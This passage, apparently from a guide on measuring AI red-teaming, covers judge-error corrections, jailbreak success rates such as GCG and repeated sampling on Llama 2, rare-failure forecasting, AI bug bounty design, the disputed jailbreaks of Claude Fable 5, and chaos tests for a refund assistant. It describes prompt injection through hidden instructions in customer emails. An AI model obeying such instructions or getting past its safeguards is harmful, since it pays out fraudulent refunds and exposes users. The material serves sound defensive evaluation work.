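The first part is the real successes it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

> p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Correcting the 4% for a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 gives 2.6%, or probably about 26 real successes among the 1,000 replies. The judge flagged about 20 of those, plus about 20 of the other 974 by mistake.

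*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample with known correct answers. The retailer could have people label some replies and compare their labels with the judge's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and requires the calibration sample to be independent of the test. The formula also requires a judge that does better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). If the judge is only slightly better, the denominator is close to zero. The corrected figure then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

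When successes are rare, a small error in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. In the example, a specificity of 0.97 would give a corrected rate of 1.3%, and 0.99 would give 3.8%. If people checked 100 failed attacks and found that the judge had wrongly flagged two, its true false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, too wide a range to be useful. It is easier to have people check all 40 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. Dividing the remaining 20 or so by the sensitivity, and then by the total number of attacks, would give roughly the same 2.6%.

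Checking flagged replies doesn't reveal the successes that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, reports that one judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the study concludes that such a result can't put an upper bound on the true failure rate without separate human data. If the retailer knew that its judge had a sensitivity of 0.2 and never raised false alarms, zero flags in 300 replies would allow a true rate of up to about 5%, five times the usual bound. If it didn't know the sensitivity, it couldn't calculate a bound.

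A published interval should account for both the judge's errors and the effect of near-copies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this in a study of scientific reviews. The researchers repeated their calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they resampled whole papers instead of individual comparisons, varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity within the uncertainty of a 164-pair calibration set, and applied the correction. They then reported the middle 95% of the results. The retailer could do the same by resampling whole templates, as long as its test includes some successes.

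### When two success rates are comparable

A buyer may want to know which of two assistants is safer, or whether a repair has helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often can't support such comparisons. A measured rate estimates an underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. To define it, testers have to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what access and resources attackers have. They also have to decide how to combine the results of several attempts at one goal.

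Chouldechova and colleagues require a comparison to have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands makes sense. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack it, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each test measures its estimand. Confidence intervals can't make up for a lack of either, because they account only for sampling error.

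One published study compared two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, a language model from Meta. One method, Generation Exploitation, varied the settings that control randomness and succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. The other, GCG, added a computed string of characters to the request and succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each request (eight responses at each of 49 settings), while GCG had one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

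Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They sent the same 100 requests to Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request at each setting. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the chance that a single response would be harmful stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave some requests that otherwise almost never succeeded a small chance, which added up over 49 attempts. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from repeated sampling at random settings.

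Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain repetition as an attack. Another group had compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, with about 50 attempts per method. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests against a small Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the unaltered requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and succeeded on 83%. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the other methods scored below 60%. A tester who claims that a clever attack works should show that it succeeds more often than an ordinary request sent the same number of times.

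Comparing attacks over an equal number of attempts is still only roughly fair, because GCG runs 500 rounds of computation to prepare its string, while repeating a request takes almost no preparation. For the retailer, it might be better to compare refunds won per dollar or per day, since money and time limit a thief.

The test material can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier group had counted as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged that an answer would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. Many of the requests asked only whether the model could do something. The retailer would make the same mistake if it tested the assistant with refund requests that its own policy permits and counted every payment as a successful attack.

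A judge's errors can also make one system look safer than another when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of the outputs from each correctly. The judge could still report attack success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This would happen if it recognised 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counted 16% of the failed ones as successes, but the rates for the second system were 90% and 30%. In a published study that they cite, a rule-based judge gave one attack a 24% success rate against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's errors separately for each system.

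The same caution applies to newer results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, according to the system card passage quoted by Schneier on Security. Converting the first figure to 15 attempts with the formula gives 44%. The gap between 44% and 20.0% doesn't show that either test is wrong, because the attacks, the scenarios and how their difficulty varies may all differ between the tests. Sol's 20.0% is better compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, which comes from the same benchmark and the same number of attempts.

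Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these conditions to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

### Estimating what the testers have not found

Suppose a longer test of the whole assistant produces 40 findings. Some are repeats, and after sorting them the testers have 12 weaknesses that turned up exactly once. If many weaknesses have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number:

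> chance that the next finding is new ≈ weaknesses seen once / total findings

The estimated chance that the next finding will be a new weakness is 12/40, or 30%. If the 40 findings came from 1,400 emails, the estimated chance that the next email will reveal a new weakness is 12/1,400, or about 0.9%. Neither number measures how many weaknesses remain or how serious they are.

*STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software. Each input makes the software follow some path through its code, and the estimate gives the chance that the next input will take a new one. After 12 hours of one run, the chance was 7 in a million. Finding a new path then took about 1.5 minutes, and was forecast to take 15 minutes at the 24-hour mark. Testers can use these figures to decide when to stop. Most new paths contain no flaw, so the chance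 of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a flaw.

Good–Turing estimation suits fuzzing because a program can keep generating inputs in much the same way, whereas human testers change what they do after a success. If they repeat a working trick to check its reliability, fewer weaknesses appear only once and the estimate is too low. If both methods that won the retailer's nine refunds had worked more than once, the estimated chance of finding a new method would have been zero. A bug bounty that pays only for the first report of a flaw makes the estimate too high, because people have little reason to report repeats. A more useful estimate could come from a separate period in which testers choose attacks by a fixed procedure and log every repeat, or from several testers who work without seeing each other's findings.

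### Forecasting rare failures

An assistant that handles millions of emails will receive messages far more dangerous than any in a test of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst message will be. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Most queries in a test may produce no bad response, but some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones give testers information about the queries they didn't sample.

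The researchers take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that the extreme values should lie close to a straight line, and extend the line to more queries. Suppose the retailer finds that one deceptive email in 100 works at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 works at least 1% of the time. These probabilities are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so a tenfold increase in emails multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. If the pattern holds, one email in 10,000 works at least 4.6% of the time (10^−1.33), and one in 100,000 at least 13% (10^−0.89).

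Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests about misuse. Across all sizes of test, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are dangerous because they give the developer false confidence. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, so the results give less support for forecasting from a thousand emails to a billion.

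The method needs the probability for each query, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at its most predictable setting. When it answered each one 10,000 times at a more random setting, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

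To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then adjusted how much each answer counted to correct for the change. If the altered model is 500 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counts as 1/500. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, so a retailer that rents its model would have to ask the developer to do it.

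Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model instead, and estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They had to use two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters, and events whose true probability they could check. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That would help distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but nobody has shown that the method works on a large commercial agent.

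These estimates depend heavily on the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, and some changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low probability for one email is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low for its paraphrases.

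### Attackers who choose differently

All the bounds and forecasts above assume that future attacks will come from the same distribution as the testers' attacks, but real attackers may choose theirs differently. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing estimate to an attacker whose resources and fuzzing program are no better than the assessor's. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for later research.

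Suppose the retailer's test shows that attacks like those of its testers succeed at most 1% of the time. If a share w of real attacks uses a method that nobody tested, and that method succeeds at a rate s, the overall success rate could be as high as:

> (1 − w) × 1% + w × s

The test provides no information about w or s. If 5% of attacks use a hidden instruction in a delivery note, and it always works, the overall rate is about 6%. If half of all attacks use it, the rate is about 50%. Sending another 100,000 emails from the same templates would not change either figure.

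In Google DeepMind's study, the weaker attackers failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3% on their success rate. That bound didn't hold for the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 13. The retailer can reduce its uncertainty about untested attacks by using more varied and more skilled testers, but it can't calculate how much remains. A daily limit in the refund tool would cap the loss through that tool even if an attacker used an untested method, provided the limit works.

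## Running a bug bounty, and what it leaves untested

A bug bounty could expose the retailer to more varied attackers, who may have skills that no single testing firm can offer. But the retailer can't control how much testing gets done, because outsiders decide whether to look, how, and for how long. Hunters who find nothing usually don't report that they looked, so the retailer doesn't get the log of failed attacks that a hired tester would provide.

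### Choosing the flaws that earn money

In 2023, OpenAI opened a bounty that paid up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded reports about how its models behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". One trick may work on a model in thousands of wordings, so an owner who paid for each of them could spend a great deal on a single weakness.

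In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some reports about behaviour. The main category is prompt injection that makes someone else's AI agent do something harmful or leak private information. The programme also covers agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, answers that reveal company secrets such as details of how its models reason, and ways to evade a ban or a block on automated use. Reports of gaining access beyond one's permissions go to the older Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports between the two programmes.

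Ordinary jailbreaks still earn nothing. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information that anyone could find with a search engine. A report outside the listed categories may earn a reward if it shows a direct path to user harm and a specific repair, so OpenAI has kept much of its 2023 standard. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the programme also excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known. This exclusion is broader than the one in OpenAI's announcement, which covers easily found information but not easily found flaws, and the difference matters because attackers will find those flaws too.

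Anthropic's standing bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), has almost the opposite scope. It offers money for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. The methods must get past Constitutional Classifiers (separate AI filters that block dangerous exchanges) and draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Narrow jailbreaks don't qualify, and hunters report ordinary software flaws through another channel.

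| Programme | What it pays for | What it leaves out | Highest reward | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Software flaws in products such as ChatGPT | Abuse and safety issues that are not security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses, since November 2026 | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | General jailbreaks | $7,500 at its launch in March 2026 | The public, by application |
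| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology bounty (2025) | One prompt that gets answers to ten forbidden questions | Every other model | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invited experts |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Narrow jailbreaks and software flaws | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |

Each exclusion limits what the owner can conclude. If OpenAI's public safety programme receives few reports, that is not evidence that its models resist jailbreaks, because the programme doesn't pay for jailbreak reports. The company runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risk in GPT-5, but a jailbreak outside both the public scope and these campaigns earns nothing. Exclusions are still reasonable, because paying for every rude reply would bring in so many reports that staff would have little time to review those about hijacked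 agents.

The retailer mainly wants to prevent undeserved refunds, so its bounty should reward any method that gets the refund tool to refund an ineligible order. Its penetration test left out images and every language except English. Paying two experts to try forty languages would be expensive, but a bounty could attract people who already speak them.

### Proving that a flaw is real

OpenAI's rules require a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time, so staff don't have to investigate flukes. If an attack email works 1% of the time and the company replays it 20 times, there is an 82% chance that every replay will fail. The hunter and the company will then argue about whether the flaw exists.

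The rule also excludes attacks that usually fail but can be repeated until they succeed. An email that works 10% of the time falls far short of the threshold, but an attacker who sends it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. A 10% success rate is serious for an agent that could leak someone's private messages.

Whatever the threshold, the owner has to decide how many replays to run. If staff replay each attack ten times and require five successes, an attack that works 60% of the time will fail about one time in six, and one that works 30% of the time will pass nearly as often. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of replays.

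The retailer can set a much lower threshold, because a program can replay an email hundreds of times on a copy of the assistant and read the results in the payment log. The retailer might replay each submitted email 300 times and accept it if at least three replays produce a refund. An email that works 2% of the time would pass this check about 94% of the time. If the assistant wrongly pays about one ordinary request in 700, as in the earlier comparison, an email no more deceptive than an ordinary request would pass only about 1% of the time.

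Universal jailbreaks need a different kind of proof. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), a single prompt had to get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. This criterion is clear, but it appears to leave out attacks that build up over a long conversation, which a real attacker could use. Anthropic instead grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion. That allows for partial success, but hunters can't predict what a finding will earn.

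### Setting the reward

In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses. A well-documented report earns a multiple of the base reward, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault and see its effects. Hunters can also earn bonuses that increase over five loyalty tiers, and short campaigns have separate funds to reward people who test new features.

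Unlike a flat reward, the bonuses for new features give OpenAI some influence over where hunters look. Hunters still don't spread their effort evenly, because they choose the targets where they expect to earn the most for their time. The loyalty scheme also favours those who have already done well at this kind of work.

The safety programme paid much less when it opened. According to SecurityWeek, a report could earn up to $7,500 if it described a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommended clear steps to fix it, though OpenAI decided the final amount. Unless OpenAI has raised that figure since, a hunter who can find both kinds of flaw has a strong financial reason to look for bad code instead of flaws in the agents. The requirement to recommend a fix may also deter people, because some of these flaws have no known fix.

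Paying only for the first report of a flaw creates another problem. If two people work for a month on the same weakness and one reports it a day earlier, the other earns nothing. The retailer could pay $3,000 for each new method and divide a further $1,000 among others who independently report it before the flaw is repaired. The retailer has to set the $1,000 total in advance, or the first hunter could increase the payout by sharing the method with friends. The retailer could also use repeat reports to judge how easy a flaw is to find.

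### Admitting hunters and protecting them

An open bounty attracts more kinds of people than a vetted one, but vetting suits dangerous subjects such as weapons, where the owner doesn't want to give strangers a list of harmful questions and pay them to get answers. For the GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI invited trusted specialists and asked other applicants for their affiliation, their record and a 150-word plan. Applications closed on 15 September 2025 and testing began the next day.

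Vetting keeps out some dangerous people and also some useful ones. A talented teenager with no affiliation or track record might be able to beat the safeguards but never be admitted to the bounty program. The owner can say that experts tested the system, but not that it resisted everyone who might want to attack it.

Hunters also need a safe harbour, a promise that they won't face legal action or account penalties if they keep to the rules. Anthropic gives accepted hunters free access to a version of its latest model with the live classifiers, for authorised red teaming only. They therefore know where they may attack and don't have to pay for each attempt.

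The retailer's promise doesn't bind its suppliers, so the retailer needs the model developer's consent, as it did for the penetration test. The hunters' emails reach the model through the retailer's account, so without that consent the developer might mistake the retailer for the attacker and suspend it. OpenAI's safety programme leaves a similar gap. Hunters who test MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools) must comply with the terms of every third party involved, and those terms, which criminals will ignore, may forbid the test.

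Hunters who follow the rules may also have worse tools than criminals do. Anthropic wants the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, to block bug bounty work and red teaming, because it can't yet reliably limit access to honest users. A hunter who asks the model for help with an attack will get a weaker model's answer instead. Criminals face the same block but have more ways around it, such as using a stolen account with fuller access.

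### Keeping up with the reports

Triage means checking incoming reports, discarding the bad ones and deciding which of the rest are urgent. It can cost more than the rewards. Suppose the retailer's bounty receives 400 reports in its first week and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all takes 200 hours, a full week's work for five people. If only eight reports are genuine and they arrive in random order, staff will read about 44 worthless ones, on average, before they reach the first real attack.

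Language models make this worse, because in a minute anyone can use one to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The sender risks almost nothing, but the owner has to investigate. Keeping rewards small does little to deter low-quality reports, since even $100 is worth a minute's work to someone who can send a thousand of them.

Automatic replay is a good defence when a program can recognise success. The retailer's replay system could reject most of the 400 reports overnight, and staff would read only those that won refunds. Owners can also use AI models. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory project, in which engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. For biological questions, a specialist may still have to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so the owner has more reason to limit entry.

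Staff also need a way to rank the genuine reports. Software companies share a scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

The retailer's rules, which are invented, might fit on one page:

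| Rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Target | A copy of the current release, with invented orders and no real money |
| Accepted flaw | Any method that gets the refund tool to pay on an ineligible order, through an email or an order detail, in any language |
| Exclusions | Strange or rude replies that move no money, and attacks on staff, the hosting or other companies' systems |
| Proof | The exact messages and the number of tries; the method must win at least three refunds in 300 replays |
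| Reward | $3,000 for a new method, and a fixed $1,000 shared among others who find it before the repair |
| Entry | Any adult who registers for a test account |
| Safe harbour | The retailer and the model's developer will take no legal or account action against hunters who follow these rules |
| Triage | A program replays every report within a day, and a person reads those that pass |
| Disclosure | Hunters may publish once the retailer has repaired the flaw, or after 90 days; if the flaw is still open then, a clerk approves every refund |
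| Public record | Each quarter, the retailer publishes the number of active accounts, messages, reports, accepted methods and open flaws |

If the program resent only the last email, a method that depends on the assistant remembering an earlier conversation would miss the replay threshold, and the program would wrongly reject it. The program must therefore repeat the whole exchange from the beginning.

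### Interpreting silence

A quiet bounty can mean that the system is strong or that few people tried to break it. Consider someone who is thinking of entering a contest like OpenAI's biology bounty. They expect to spend 200 hours on it and put their chance of winning the $25,000 prize at 5%. Both figures are guesses, but they give an expected reward of:

> 5% × $25,000 / 200 hours = $6.25 an hour

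To average $100 an hour, a specialist would need an 80% chance of winning or a prize of $400,000. Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 raises the expected pay to only $8.75 an hour.

Competition lowers the expected reward further. Suppose 20 equally good hunters enter, each with an independent 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and only the first to find one is paid. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, but each hunter's chance of winning is only 3.2%, so the expected reward falls to about $4 an hour. The owner gets a good search if all 20 do the work, but the low expected reward gives each of them a reason not to.

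OpenAI softened this by offering $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, and possible smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so a second hunter with a different method can still earn the full amount. Many people are also motivated by curiosity, reputation or a sense of duty, which the sum leaves out. But a hunter who can't publish the method gains less reputation from finding it.

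The retailer can estimate how much a lack of reports should reassure it. Suppose it initially sees a 50% chance that its assistant has a serious flaw, and thinks a determined group of hunters would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If it knows that such a group tried and found nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17%. If there was only a 20% chance that anyone tried seriously, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 46%. The retailer would learn far more by finding out how hard people tried than by waiting another month for reports.

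The owner of a live product may not be able to tell how many people tried and failed to break it, because an unsuccessful hunter looks much like any other customer. A closed bounty separates hunters from customers. Anthropic's hunters must open accounts with addresses from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and use a separate route to the model. OpenAI ran its biology contest on a dedicated platform. Both companies should therefore be able to count the people who tried, the messages they sent and the methods they repeated. Nasr and colleagues used records like these to calculate how few of their contest's entries succeeded, which they could not have done from the winning entries alone.

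Counts don't show whether hunters tried different things. The hurried testers in Feffer and colleagues' study had reason to take the easiest route, and a cash prize gives hunters even more. The owner can fill some of the gaps by studying the bounty's records and then hiring testers to work on the areas hunters rarely tried.

Confidentiality makes all of this hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the biology bounty covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's agreement lets hunters reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to discuss a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. If Anthropic described a result too favourably, the hunters best placed to object would need its permission to do so.

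The owner could at least let participants confirm or dispute the number of hunters, hours and successes, which would not reveal a method.

### The thousand hours on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added classifiers that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an external bug bounty on the cyber classifiers had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing.

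A thousand hours could be one person working full-time for about six months, 25 people working for a week each, or 500 people working for two hours each, and these would be very different tests. If five experts had spent 200 hours each, the formula for zero successes would still allow a 45% chance that the next such expert would win. Anthropic's launch post doesn't report how the hours were divided between people or describe the hunters' skills and rewards.

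Real attackers can exceed that total quickly. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of the first 100 million users spent a single hour trying to jailbreak it, they would spend 1,000 hours between them, as much as the whole bounty. Most would be less skilled than the bounty hunters, but they wouldn't have to follow any rules.

Hours of testing are also a poor measure of progress. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window, although neither it nor the other outside organisations had completed one. A strong team may therefore have come closer in a few days than the entire bounty did. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this next to its own favourable result. It was similarly careful in the summary of its system card, which called breaking the cyber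 safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The claim was also narrow, because Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or piece of software that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards weren't there. Hunters could have found a dozen ways to get forbidden help with one task without making the claim false. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to these smaller jailbreaks. It also said that governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total red teaming Fable 5.

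#### A public claim of a jailbreak

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers about subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives, and credited a method that used several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. In its view, the hacker had bypassed the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't bypassed the classifiers.

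If Anthropic is right, this doesn't contradict the bounty result. Outsiders can't easily check, because they have only screenshots, while the company has the records that show which model wrote each answer. The fallback to Opus 4.8 might explain some of the confusion, although Anthropic tells users when it happens. A neutral reviewer with access to the logs could have settled the factual part of the dispute quickly. Someone would still have to judge whether an answer gives "meaningful" help to a criminal, and here Anthropic, which sells the model, made that judgement.

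#### The Amazon report

A second report had far greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and restricted foreign nationals' access to both models on 12 June. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the restrictions to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

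Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't cause the recall of a commercial product, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Many weaker models, such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work.

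That comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced something more dangerous on a harder target. The safeguard also failed by Anthropic's own rules, even if the result was harmless, because the model wrote an exploit and Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development.

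Almost everything public about the dispute comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence by then. The government may have known more than it told the company.

The controls ended on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that covers only that technique. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

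#### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

The bounty had counted universal jailbreaks, while the government reacted to a narrow one. To give companies and governments a common measure, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a cyber jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
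- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, or "critical". If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

Under this system, the same behaviour can score differently at different times. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would score 0. The Amazon technique would presumably also score at or near 0, because weaker models could do the same work.

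Scoring jailbreaks is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but not what to record. A level-0 jailbreak still shows that someone got past the safeguard, and the same method may become dangerous when the model improves. A bounty that paid only for high scores would discourage hunters from reporting these early signs. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne channel where researchers can report any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. This is wider in scope than its biology bounty, though its announcements mention no payment.

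Anthropic also changed the wording of its claim for the next version, Fable 5.1, reporting in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same as it does on the draft scale, that statement would be true even if someone had found a level 3 jailbreak. "No universal jailbreak" and "no critical jailbreak" are different claims, so a buyer can't compare them to tell whether Fable 5.1 is harder to break than Fable 5.

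## Running chaos experiments, and what they leave untested

Penetration testers and bounty hunters usually attack the support assistant while its filters are working. But filters also break by accident, and a thief's email that arrives while one is down may reach the model unchecked. A chaos experiment can show what the rest of the system does when that happens.

### The method at Netflix

An old rule for keeping a computer system running was to install proven equipment and leave it alone. Basiri and colleagues explain that Netflix couldn't follow this rule because its engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day. Chaos Monkey shut down servers at random, which gave those engineers a strong reason to write software that survives the loss of any one server. Netflix later built a tool that makes requests between its services fail and can limit the failures to chosen users.

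Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with an imagined experiment on the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If the service breaks, Netflix can start the video from the beginning, so people should still be able to watch. Following *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the engineers would:

1. Define the steady state. For Netflix this is the number of stream starts per second, which rises and falls predictably over the day.
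2. Predict that the steady state will survive the fault. Without bookmarks, customers should start about as many streams as before.
3. Pick a small percentage of users and divide them into an experimental group and a control group.
4. Inject the fault, here by making every bookmark request from the experimental group fail.
5. Limit the damage by watching finer measures, such as response times, and stopping early if they go wrong.
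6. Compare the two groups. Without a control group, the engineers might blame the fault for a drop that a public holiday caused.
7. Repair any weakness and run the experiment again.
8. Automate the experiment, because each later change to the system makes the old result less reliable.

Netflix runs these experiments on the live service because it can't fully reproduce its system for a test. Basiri and colleagues would want live experiments even if a full copy were possible, since simulated customers never behave quite like real ones. Some failures also appear only when services interact. At Netflix, for example, a cache stored a service's temporary error and kept returning it to other programs that made the same request.

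Experiments on live systems can cause more disruption than planned. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on chaos engineering, describes experiments that were meant to affect a small percentage of users but spread to more, and engineers had to stop them in an emergency. This risk may be why *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing about chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that cover live experiments.

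### Faults to inject into an AI system

The retailer can't break a model that runs on its developer's computers. Netflix similarly couldn't switch off Amazon's cloud regions, so it redirected traffic as if one had gone down. The retailer can put a small program between the assistant and each service it depends on to delay, alter or drop the replies.

| Fault | How engineers can inject it | What could go wrong |
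|---|---|---|
| Model time-out | Delay the model's reply beyond the time limit | The software tries again, and the customer gets two different answers |
| Rate limit | Return the error a supplier sends when a customer makes too many requests | The assistant gives up, and nobody answers the email |
| Truncated retrieval | Cut off the end of the refund policy before the model reads it | The assistant misses the exception for gift cards |
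| Stale retrieval | Supply yesterday's order record | The assistant refunds an order that a clerk refunded this morning |
| Malformed tool result | Rename a field or damage a number | A $20 order looks like a $200 order |
| Lost confirmation | Let the refund tool pay, then drop its reply | The assistant pays again |
| Fallback to another model | Send requests to the backup model | The backup obeys hidden instructions that the main model ignores |
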